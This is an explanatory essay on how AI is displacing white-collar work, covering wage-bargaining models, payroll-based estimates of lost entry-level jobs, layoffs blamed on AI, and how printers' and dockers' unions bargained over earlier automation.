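# AI displacement of white-collar workers and the weakness of individual bargaining in tech

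## What decides whether workers share in the gains from automation?

Automation is the use of machines or programs to do tasks that people did before. For most of its history it mainly affected farm and factory work. Artificial intelligence (AI), especially systems that produce text and computer code, has extended it to white-collar work such as programming, customer support, accounting and legal drafting. Displacement is the loss of tasks or jobs to a machine or program, whether the employer lays people off or never hires them. It usually makes production cheaper, and people have argued since the first textile machines about whether the affected workers share in the gain. The argument is different in technology firms and other professional workplaces, where pay is high, few people belong to a union and nearly everyone agrees terms individually with the employer.

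### What automation does to the demand for labour

Automation acts on tasks rather than whole jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat the making of any product as a range of tasks, each done by either people or capital (machines and software). A shirt requires design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, but also accounting and marketing. When capital takes over some tasks, the people who did them lose work, which is called the displacement effect. The productivity effect increases the demand for labour, because the product becomes cheaper to make, so the firm produces more of it and needs more people for the tasks that machines still cannot do. Technology also brings labour back into production by creating new tasks that people do better than machines.

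The displacement and productivity effects together determine whether a firm's wage bill rises or falls. Suppose a firm has value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) of $10 million and pays 60 per cent of it to staff, a wage bill of $6 million. It then automates some tasks, and the staff's share falls to 50 per cent. The wage bill drops to $5.5 million if value added grows to $11 million, but rises to $6.5 million if value added grows to $13 million. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always cuts labour's share, so the wage bill falls unless value added grows enough to offset the cut.

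A mediocre machine can therefore harm workers more than a brilliant one. Acemoglu and Restrepo call mediocre machines "so-so technologies". Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human agents but worked so poorly that the productivity gain was probably small. The gain depends on how much the employer saves, so it should be larger when AI replaces well-paid workers such as engineers. That is mildly good for the demand for labour in general, but less good for the workers replaced.

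Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement by automation reduced the demand for labour in the United States by 0.48 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent, almost offsetting the loss. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.7 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 per cent. But their method assumes competitive markets and attributes to automation any fall in an industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital cannot explain, so it cannot distinguish an industry that automated from one whose workers merely lost bargaining power.

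Computers created programming, along with other new tasks such as database design and computer security, so the programmers whose work AI now does owe their jobs to an earlier round of automation. AI is already creating some new tasks too, such as checking its output. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports on a Danish survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do or speed up many of their tasks. About 8 per cent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks in workplaces where the employer did nothing to promote the tools, compared with about 17 per cent where employers actively promoted them.

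Some workers can lose even if total demand for labour holds up. In the model in Freund and Mann (2026), *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, when AI takes over one task in a job, the remaining tasks matter more. If AI takes over coding, a developer who is good with clients may gain, while one whose talent is coding loses. Freund and Mann project that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average and high exposure harms them, with wide differences between people in the same occupation.

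The extreme case is a worker whom AI can replace completely. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), that worker's wage equals the price of AI doing the same work, so it falls as AI gets cheaper, while workers who are still needed alongside AI gain. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the average wage falls only if AI replaces labour more easily than existing estimates suggest. But the average can rise even if AI can almost completely replace workers in a particular occupation.

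### Where the gain can go

Higher output per worker does not by itself raise anyone's pay. If an accounting firm employs ten clerks at $60,000 each and a program lets eight of them do the work of all ten, the firm saves $120,000 a year in wages. The software supplier might take $30,000 of that in licence fees. The other $90,000 could go to the owners as profit, to clients through lower fees, to the eight remaining clerks as a raise or a shorter week, or to the two who left as severance pay and retraining.

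Workers' share of the gains from automation depends on more than the technology. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) lists six other factors: competition in the product market, ownership, taxation, demand for labour, collective bargaining and workers' say over how their employer uses the system. If rival firms also automate, competition passes the savings on to customers. When a few companies control the AI systems, they can charge more for access. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds ownership of the data that improve the system, a sensitive issue for workers whose own output serves as the data.

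Employers' expectations give some idea of how the gains from automation might be divided. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,736 German tax advisory firms, in which a randomly selected group saw expert estimates of how much of their staff's work software could already do. The estimate for tax clerks was 100 per cent, far higher than most firms had guessed. Firms that revised their view expected 1.6 percentage points more revenue growth and 2.6 points more profit growth, but only 0.3 points more wage growth. Clients stood to gain little, because a government schedule fixes most fees. Clerks might have been expected to gain more, since they were scarce, with more than three vacancies for each unemployed clerk. The result is only suggestive, because the experiment measured expectations rather than actual pay, and pay scales for most tax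 occupations leave little room for quick raises.

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey of Danish workers to official earnings records and compared chatbot users with similar workers who did not use them. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, they found no effect on earnings and could rule out an average effect above 2 per cent. This held even for people who used chatbots daily and reported large productivity gains. Most workers in these occupations negotiate with their employer every year, so they had the opportunity to ask for more. The records end in December 2024, and later systems could have different effects.

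Wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. The hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share, which for a whole country is the part of national income that employees receive as wages and benefits. Wages therefore rise if automation raises output per hour by more than it cuts the share. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. This optimistic result depends on how much power employers have over pay, because their proof assumes a competitive economy. They add that if the labour share falls because firms use market power to take a larger share of income, wages should fall with it.

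### The wage bargain

Economists describe the division of a gain between one worker and one employer with a short formula:

wage = outside option + bargaining share × (value to the employer − outside option)

A worker's outside option is what they would get without a deal, such as pay in another job. The surplus is what the worker and employer gain together by making a deal, and it equals the value of the worker's output minus the outside option. The bargaining share is the fraction of the surplus that goes to the worker. The part of the wage above the outside option is called a rent, which is the amount the worker would lose by having to leave.

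Suppose a programmer's work is worth $200,000 a year to an employer, the best alternative job pays $120,000, and the programmer gets half of the $80,000 surplus. The wage is then $160,000, which includes a rent of $40,000 above the alternative. If other firms adopt AI, need fewer programmers and cut their offers to $80,000, the surplus grows to $120,000 and the wage falls to $140,000. The programmer earns $20,000 less despite being as productive as before. The rent rises to $60,000, but only because the alternative job now pays less, so losing the current job would cost the programmer more.

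A bargaining share of one half is high. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies of how much pay rises when a firm becomes more productive, and arrived at a share of about one tenth. The table shows the same example with both shares and adds the case in which AI makes the programmer more valuable.

| Value to employer | Outside option | Wage if share is one half | Wage if share is one tenth |
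|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $120,000 | $160,000 | $128,000 |
| $200,000 | $80,000 | $140,000 | $92,000 |
| $240,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 | $132,000 |
| $240,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 | $96,000 |

A programmer with a bargaining share of one tenth gets a $4,000 raise after becoming $40,000 more valuable to the employer, but loses $36,000 if the outside option falls by $40,000. The pay of workers with little bargaining power depends mostly on their alternatives. If AI raises the value of the work and weakens the alternatives by the same amount, even the pay of a worker with a share of one half stays the same.

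The employer also has alternatives, which the simple formula leaves out. Suppose the employer could gain $40,000 a year by giving the programmer's work to an AI system instead. The surplus then shrinks from $80,000 to $40,000, and the wage falls from $160,000 to $140,000, although rival offers have not changed. The employer need not buy the system for this to happen. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2023) presents a model of the US economy in which the option to automate an unfilled post holds wages down. The paper also finds that when computing equipment became cheaper, real wages fell more in the industries most exposed to automation, even after allowing for differences in union membership. In an extended version of the model, machines replace low-skill workers and make high-skill workers more valuable. It is no longer obvious which group software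 engineers belong to.

The formula describes real pay badly in one respect. Jäger and colleagues studied four Austrian reforms that raised unemployment benefits, which should strengthen a worker's fallback. The formula implies that wages should rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefit, but they rose by less than one cent. One possible explanation is that the fallback that counts is a competing job offer, not unemployment. Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2022), in *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?*, looked at what happened to people in Washington State who held two jobs when pay in one of them changed. Among the best-paid quarter of workers, a raise in one job led to higher pay in the other. Among lower-paid workers, it led people to quit the other job, with no raise. The formula seems to fit well-paid professionals better than most workers, which has helped them while offers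 were improving. Their pay would also be the most exposed when offers dry up if the same link holds in reverse, but the study's result on better offers does not establish that.

### Bargaining alone and bargaining together

Bargaining power matters because changing jobs takes time and money. In a perfectly competitive labour market, a worker could leave at once for an equally good job, so the outside option would equal the wage and there would be no rent to divide. *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024), a report for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, points to the trouble of finding and applying for posts, changing commutes, rearranging childcare and switching health insurance. Together, these small obstacles let an employer pay less than a rival might.

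Bivens and Zipperer conclude that the balance of power, not technology, decides whether workers gain, and that productivity growth has not historically raised unemployment. They have a point about the economy as a whole, but their evidence concerns total employment, and they accept that particular sectors lose jobs and that some people never find work as good again. Power and technology also seem hard to separate under the wage formula, since a program that replaces a worker improves the employer's alternative directly.

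Some employers post a wage and leave applicants to accept it or not. Under individual bargaining, each worker negotiates pay and terms alone, which favours those with the best outside options or the most skill in using them. *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market* (Caldwell, Haegele and Heining, 2026) surveyed 772 German firms and found that most were willing to negotiate this way. Under collective bargaining, workers negotiate as a group, usually through a union that can strike. An employer can often replace one programmer at modest cost, but would find it much harder to replace all of them in the same week. Economists call a labour market atomised when nearly all workers bargain alone and have no standing organisation, as is the case in most of the technology industry.

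Software developers and many other professionals earned high pay for decades while bargaining individually, which made organising look unnecessary. But workers who can bargain for only a small share of the value they create may still earn a high salary, either because that value is large or because rival firms are bidding for scarce people. While skills stay scarce, it is difficult to tell from the salary alone which reason applies. The spread of AI makes it possible to find out, because AI can raise the value of the work while making the person who does it easier to replace. If professional pay depended on scarcity, it should fall as skills become less scarce, and workers without a union will have little else to bargain with. If it depended on something more lasting, such as knowledge of a firm's own systems and customers that no program can readily acquire, individuals may keep their share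 of the gains without a union.

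## How much white-collar work has AI displaced so far?

As of December 2026, economists' estimates ranged from no measurable effect to well over a million missing jobs, largely because they counted different things. Displacement includes both layoffs and jobs that employers decide not to fill. Layoffs are recorded, but unfilled jobs usually aren't, so measuring them means estimating how many people employers would have hired without AI.

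### The gap among young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Software developers and customer service staff are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are among the least exposed.

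Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group, so the study found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. That left 89 young workers in the exposed groups for every 100 in November 2022. Matching the growth in the other groups would have meant 110, so the shortfall is 19 per cent, which is the headline figure.

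The same calculation gave 15 per cent with data up to July 2025. Earlier editions led with estimates from a statistical model that allowed for shocks to individual firms. Those estimates were 13 per cent with data to July 2025 and 16 per cent with data to September 2025, and neither is directly comparable with the new figure. Experienced workers show no similar gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

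The 19 per cent measures a gap between two sets of occupations, not the number of young people without work. A graduate who becomes a home health aide instead of a programmer widens the gap by lowering employment in one set and raising it in the other. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 2 per cent.

Employers opened the gap by hiring less rather than firing more. Since 2022, the rate at which people leave or lose their jobs has fallen for all ages, and for young workers it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Hiring rates also fell, and for young workers they fell further in highly exposed occupations. Layoffs may matter more in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Hyman and others on California unemployment insurance claims, which found tentative signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated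 workers in exposed jobs.

AI's effect on employment seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether users in each occupation hand whole tasks to Claude or work through them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. Where this was one standard deviation more common, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, about 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30, and almost the same among workers over 40. One proposed explanation is that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained on the job, which would explain why it hurts beginners most.

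Base pay has hardly moved. Real starting salaries for young recruits are not clearly related to AI exposure, perhaps because employers find it easier to leave posts empty than to cut pay. The records omit bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of pay in the most exposed professions, so some decline in these could have gone unnoticed. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper that compares new graduates by college major, finds that among those with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Payroll figures for programmers do not capture that loss because they exclude, for example, a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop.

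### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Their own checks give good reasons for that caution, the most important of which is education.

Among firms in the data since 2018, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. But exposed occupations also employ many more graduates, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Among firms in the data since 2021, the same adjustment shrinks the gap from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Which estimate is better depends on why young workers in occupations with more graduates fared worse. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes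 part of AI's own effect. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth.

The pandemic also distorted the starting point. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, which had been undone by November 2022. The remaining 17 points are harder to attribute to over-hiring, since a correction should stop at the old level. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates these figures monthly, notes that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 under the fullest set of controls. It attributes the earlier falls mostly to causes other than AI.

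Interest rates are the other common explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022 and higher rates discourage hiring. The 18-point difference is unchanged after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. However, the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms that relied on cheap capital. The timing gives some support to the sceptics. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Curto Millet, which found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations but that the fall began in 2022. ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year.

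Researchers also disagree about how much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring is due to remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link in online professional profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP records and still found a link with AI. Neither side has established why the two datasets give different results.

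The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it leaves out new firms, which may have hired some of the people that older ones did not. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services the gap was similar in the two sources, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the discrepancy comes from education, health care and public administration. The ADP figures therefore seem to be a fair guide to technology, finance and professional firms but a poor one to the economy as a whole.

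Comparisons within individual firms point the same way as the main result, but they shifted after improvements to the data processing. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the revision, acknowledges that this shift raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

Differences between states also support AI as a cause. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19 per cent, in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce, and least in the states that use it least. But the states that use Claude heavily probably also have large technology industries, which had their own reasons to stop hiring. If the estimates that control for education are right, AI and any other unmeasured causes account for between a third and a half of the raw gap.

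### Estimates for white-collar work as a whole

A much larger estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that promotes retraining. Its main finding, as summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 growth path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers, which fits the payroll evidence.

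The 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued, and a trend line starting in a different year would give a different shortfall. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Over-hiring explains the fall since 2023 more easily than it explains why employment is below its earlier path. RAISE US's main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). It is hard to tell which way these partnerships would bias an estimate, because AI companies benefit when their products seem powerful but suffer when they are seen as destroying jobs.

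The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, reached the opposite conclusion in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that the Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and no clear shift in the mix of occupations with the arrival of AI.

A null result like this is compatible with a real loss of jobs among young workers, because they are a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of the Stanford sample in November 2022, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups. If 21 of every 100 such jobs are missing, the loss is about 40,000 jobs in a sample of 4.6 million, or just under 1 per cent, which is easy to miss in an overall employment figure.

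Unemployment is an even blunter measure. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use at work might be widespread enough to show up in the data. They found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking was nearly two percentage points higher, but it also showed no significant increase. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence about whether graduates took worse jobs, since a graduate working in a shop counts as employed.

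### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Layoff counts seem more reliable than trend lines because each entry is a company's announcement. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Only about 1,200 came in October (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Goldman sees the effects mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology.

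The count misses every post that employers left empty. It also relies on employers' explanations, which can overstate or understate AI's role. A company that hired too many people or is losing customers may say that AI has made it more efficient, because investors prefer that explanation. Another company may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity.

In February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000, and directly blamed AI for the cuts. Jack Dorsey, its co-founder and head, told shareholders that the business was strong and that a much smaller team with AI tools could do more and do it better. But Block had grown rapidly during the pandemic, and Dorsey conceded that it had over-hired. Nobody outside the company can say how many of the 4,000 or so jobs AI had taken over and how many Block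 would have cut anyway. Those 4,000 jobs would make up about 2 per cent of Goldman's total.

Meta gave a different reason when it told staff in April 2026 that it would lay off about a tenth of its workforce, around 8,000 people, and close 6,000 open posts. It said the cuts would make it more efficient and help offset its other investments, of which AI is by far the largest. On that account, people lost their jobs because Meta wanted the money for AI, whether or not AI could do their work. A count of AI layoffs might include the 8,000, depending on how the analyst reads the announcement, but it would leave out the 6,000 closed posts.

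Layoffs are a small part of total displacement, but they harm the people who lose their jobs. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study by Goldman's analysts, which found that people who lose jobs in occupations exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. Experience therefore seems to protect people only while they are employed.

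### Software developers

The evidence does not show mass displacement of programmers, even though AI now writes much of the code at leading technology companies. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab data, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen sharply since late 2022 and the next-youngest groups have shrunk modestly, but the number of older developers has grown. Customer service staff follow a similar pattern. The total number of developers can therefore hold steady while beginners find it much harder to enter the field.

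Pay does not suggest a glut of programmers either. Base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, although the difference has since narrowed. Hiring changes may explain part of this, since average pay for young developers would rise without anyone getting a raise if firms mainly stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors.

Job advertisements in industries with widespread AI use also seem to have shifted towards experienced workers. Irwin and Brown report that the entry-level share of postings in these industries was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the wider economy was almost unchanged. This does not show that employers advertised more senior posts in total, and advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring now that AI makes them so easy to write.

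The pattern also extends beyond programming. The gap for young workers is about the same size when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they exclude technology firms. This is evidence that a slump in the technology industry alone didn't cause the gap, and it suggests that young accountants or marketers face much the same problem as young programmers.

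### The likely scale

None of these sources measures the total number of jobs AI has displaced. The Burning Glass shortfall is about 4.5 per cent of the white-collar jobs that the old trend would have produced, but it measures displacement by AI only if interest rates and the pandemic caused none of it. Goldman's 208,000 is not a reliable minimum, because some companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

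If AI caused a third to a half of the gap among young workers, it has displaced the equivalent of 0.3 to 0.45 per cent of employment in the ADP payroll sample. The same share of the roughly 160 million US jobs gives a rough guess of 500,000 to 700,000. The true figure is probably lower, because exposed jobs make up a larger share of the sample than of the economy, and some young people found work at firms outside the sample. A total in the hundreds of thousands therefore seems more plausible than zero or 1.5 million, and the gap was still widening in June 2026.

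The losses have fallen mainly on people trying to enter an occupation, while those who already have jobs there have mostly kept them. Someone whom nobody hires has no employer to bargain with, alone or through a union. Workers with jobs are not entirely safe either, because hiring rates have fallen at every age, which leaves them fewer jobs to move to if bargaining fails.

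## How did organised workers meet earlier machines, and what did they win?

Organised workers rarely tried to keep earlier machines out for good. They usually demanded something in return for accepting them, such as higher wages, pensions or job guarantees. Here too, most of the gains went to people who already had jobs in the trade rather than people trying to get them.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811–13 and again after 1815. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that many of them were bargaining, though their name now stands for blind hatred of technology. Stocking knitters in the East Midlands mostly rented their frames from the firms that employed them, and they smashed frames, old and new, to force those firms to give way on wages. Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters worked in scattered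 villages, where strikes were hard to maintain, and by breaking frames they ensured that nobody else could take over the work. They also had few lawful alternatives, since Parliament had banned unions and collective bargaining in 1799, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*.

Other workers did object to the machines themselves, though selectively. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Some machine-breaking worked for a while. Wiltshire's wool shearmen delayed mechanisation after 1802. Farm labourers wrecked threshing machines in 1830, and farmers never brought back nearly as many, though the labourers soon lost the wage rises they had won. Hobsbawm concedes that some employers also disliked the machines, so it is uncertain how much of this the workers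 achieved.

Resistance often came too late. Employers tended to install machines when work was plentiful and few people felt threatened. By the next slump, new workers were running the machines and the old hands had no leverage left. Hobsbawm thinks the shearmen did better because they were skilled, organised and still controlled much of the hiring in their trade. The later bargains also depended heavily on whether employers still needed the workers' consent when the machine arrived.

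### Printers

A daily newspaper is worth little a day late, so publishers could not stockpile copies before a strike, which gave typesetters unusual power. In the 1880s the Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast whole lines of type from molten metal, threatened the jobs of hand typesetters. Their union, the International Typographical Union (ITU), accepted the machine but insisted that its own members operate it. Jobs then grew because faster typesetting let newspapers print more pages, according to the American Postal Workers Union's history *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003). In the terms of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the productivity effect outweighed the displacement effect.

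The printers' control over typesetting eventually extended to work that was never used. When an advertisement arrived already typeset, union rules had printers set it again and melt down the new type unused, as *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) describes. Computerised typesetting was a much greater threat than the Linotype because it needed far fewer people.

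In December 1962 the ITU's New York local, known as Big Six, went on strike at four newspapers, and other publishers in the employers' association closed theirs in response. The stoppage lasted 114 days and idled about 17,000 people, including reporters, pressmen and elevator operators. Time's *Two Men* quotes the local's president, Bertram Powers, as saying that the only thing that counts is "muscle". After the strike, the Times and the Herald Tribune doubled their weekday price to ten cents, partly to pay for the settlement, the Daily News reported. *The Long Goodbye* (Sherman, 2012) concludes that the strike helped to close four of the city's newspapers. The typesetting jobs at those papers were lost too.

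The surviving papers gave up their right to introduce new kinds of automation in 1965. That year the New York Post tried for weeks to install a typesetting computer, and the union demanded half of the wages it would save, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*. The publisher, Dorothy Schiff, refused to pay anything while the paper was struggling financially, and abandoned the computer. The union's demand was for half of the savings before subtracting the cost of the machine, and half is far more than the one tenth that studies of pay and productivity suggest is typical. If a computer saved $400,000 a year in wages and cost $250,000 a year to run, the net gain would be $150,000, but the union's share would be $200,000, so the publisher would do better without the computer. Splitting the net gain equally would give each side $75,000.

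The Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters, clerks and janitors, had much less power than the ITU. The ITU's national president said that the Guild could not close a single newspaper by striking on its own. The Times promised to cut ITU members' jobs only as people retired or quit, but refused to promise the same to all Guild members (Time's *Another Blackout in New York*). Guild officials also worried that the printers' resistance would close more papers, since typesetters could move to commercial print shops and reporters could not.

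The printers' veto lost most of its force in May 1974. During a stoppage, the Daily News printed two million copies a day without its printers, according to extracts from Sherman's article in History of Information's *The International Typographical Union Local No. 6 Goes on Strike*. Sherman calls the stoppage a strike, while a photo caption in Tamiment Library's *Guide to the Daily Worker and the Daily World Negatives Collection* describes the printers as locked out.

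Two months later the union reached an eleven-year contract with the Times and the Daily News. It let the publishers automate typesetting completely in return for guaranteeing the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times (History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*). Members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41 (Time's *New York Goes Modern*). The Times printed its last Linotype issue in July 1978.

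It is a little surprising that the publishers paid so much after the Daily News had shown it could print without the union. One likely reason is that a job guarantee for an ageing workforce costs less every year. A long dispute would also have been expensive, since other newspaper unions might have refused to cross the picket lines.

The Washington Post signed a similar contract in 1974, when it employed about 1,000 printers. About a fifth of those with regular posts took a buyout at once, around 500 printers remained in 1980, and the last ones left with severance packages soon after 2000. In Detroit, newspapers offered about 90 printers with lifetime guarantees $70,000 each, plus continued health cover, to retire early, according to CWA, their union's parent body.

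The guarantees did not help people who wanted to become printers. Sherman says the New York contract kept the union from bringing younger printers into composing rooms, and by 2012 only one worker covered by the guarantee was still on the Times payroll. National membership of the ITU fell from about 120,000 in the late 1960s to about 45,000 in 1986, when it merged into another union. Freeman, in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, finds much the same result across five groups of New York workers, including printers, dockers and garment workers. Their unions had some success in protecting members' jobs but less in preserving blue-collar jobs for future generations.

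### West Coast dockers

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, represented dockers on the US West Coast. It negotiated one contract for the whole coast, so a shipping company could not divert its cargo to a cheaper port nearby. It had also shown that it would strike. Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979) counts more than 20 major port strikes and about 1,300 local stoppages between 1934 and 1948.

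The dockers had used this power to win rules that limited how hard they worked. One rule capped each sling load, the bundle of cargo a crane lifted, at 2,100 pounds. Another required eight men in a ship's hold. According to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, often only four worked at a time while the other four drank coffee and played cards. By 1957 the union's leaders could see that trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo, and they feared the government would eventually impose changes on worse terms. They decided to let employers buy out the rules.

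The result was the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), signed by the union and the association of shipping and dock employers. Under its terms, employers could:

- set their own sling loads wherever the method of work had changed, within safe limits
- stop paying for cargo to be handled more than once
- cut the basic gang in the hold from eight men to four
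- use any labour-saving machine
- decide staffing for new methods at once, leaving any disagreement to arbitration afterwards.

The union kept the right to object to a "speed-up", but the agreement defined the term narrowly, as an onerous workload for an individual worker. Higher output from machines or smaller gangs did not count.

In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a joint fund, which already held $1.5 million from an earlier deal. The total was $29 million. About $3 million a year went towards early retirement, death benefits and cash payments for long service. The other $2 million a year backed a guarantee of weekly pay, which Keesling puts at 35 hours. The guarantee had several limits:

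- It applied only if hours fell because of the new methods, not because trade was slow.
- If the fund ran short, workers' benefits would shrink in proportion.
- If dockers stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day.
- It covered only "present fully registered" dockers and clerks.

The last limit left out casual workers, partly registered men and anyone who joined later. More than a third of members voted against the deal, and younger men criticised it most sharply. Eric Hoffer, a docker and well-known writer, argued that a generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited.

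Employers seem to have done very well out of the agreement. Keesling cites an estimate that they were $120 million better off by 1966, and Carlsson puts their savings at about $200 million. If the lower figure is net of payments into the fund, the dockers' $29 million was between 15 and 20 per cent of the gain. That is not much more than the typical one tenth, although it leaves out any wage increases that the new methods made possible.

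Keesling's figures on what happened to the work come from the employers' association. The tonnage counts bulk cargo such as grain at one fifth of its weight.

| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Hours worked (million) | Tons per hour | Labour cost per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
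| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

Trade grew so quickly in the early 1960s that hours rose despite the new methods, and the guarantee never paid out. The union shared the unspent $13 million among its members in 1966, which gave each fully registered docker $1,223. That year's contract also dropped the guarantee and raised the lump sum for retiring at 62 or later, after 25 years' service, from $7,920 to $13,000. Hours then began to fall, and by 1970, with no guarantee in place, they were a quarter below their 1966 level.

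The main cause of the later losses was the shipping container, which workers far from the docks could pack and unpack. The ILWU struck for 134 days in 1971–72, largely over who would do that work. *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*, a US government chronology, records a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and 18 hours for partly registered men, whom the first guarantee had excluded. Employers also agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports. The same chronology reports that a federal judge struck down the tax within months, along with rules that reserved some of the packing for ILWU members.

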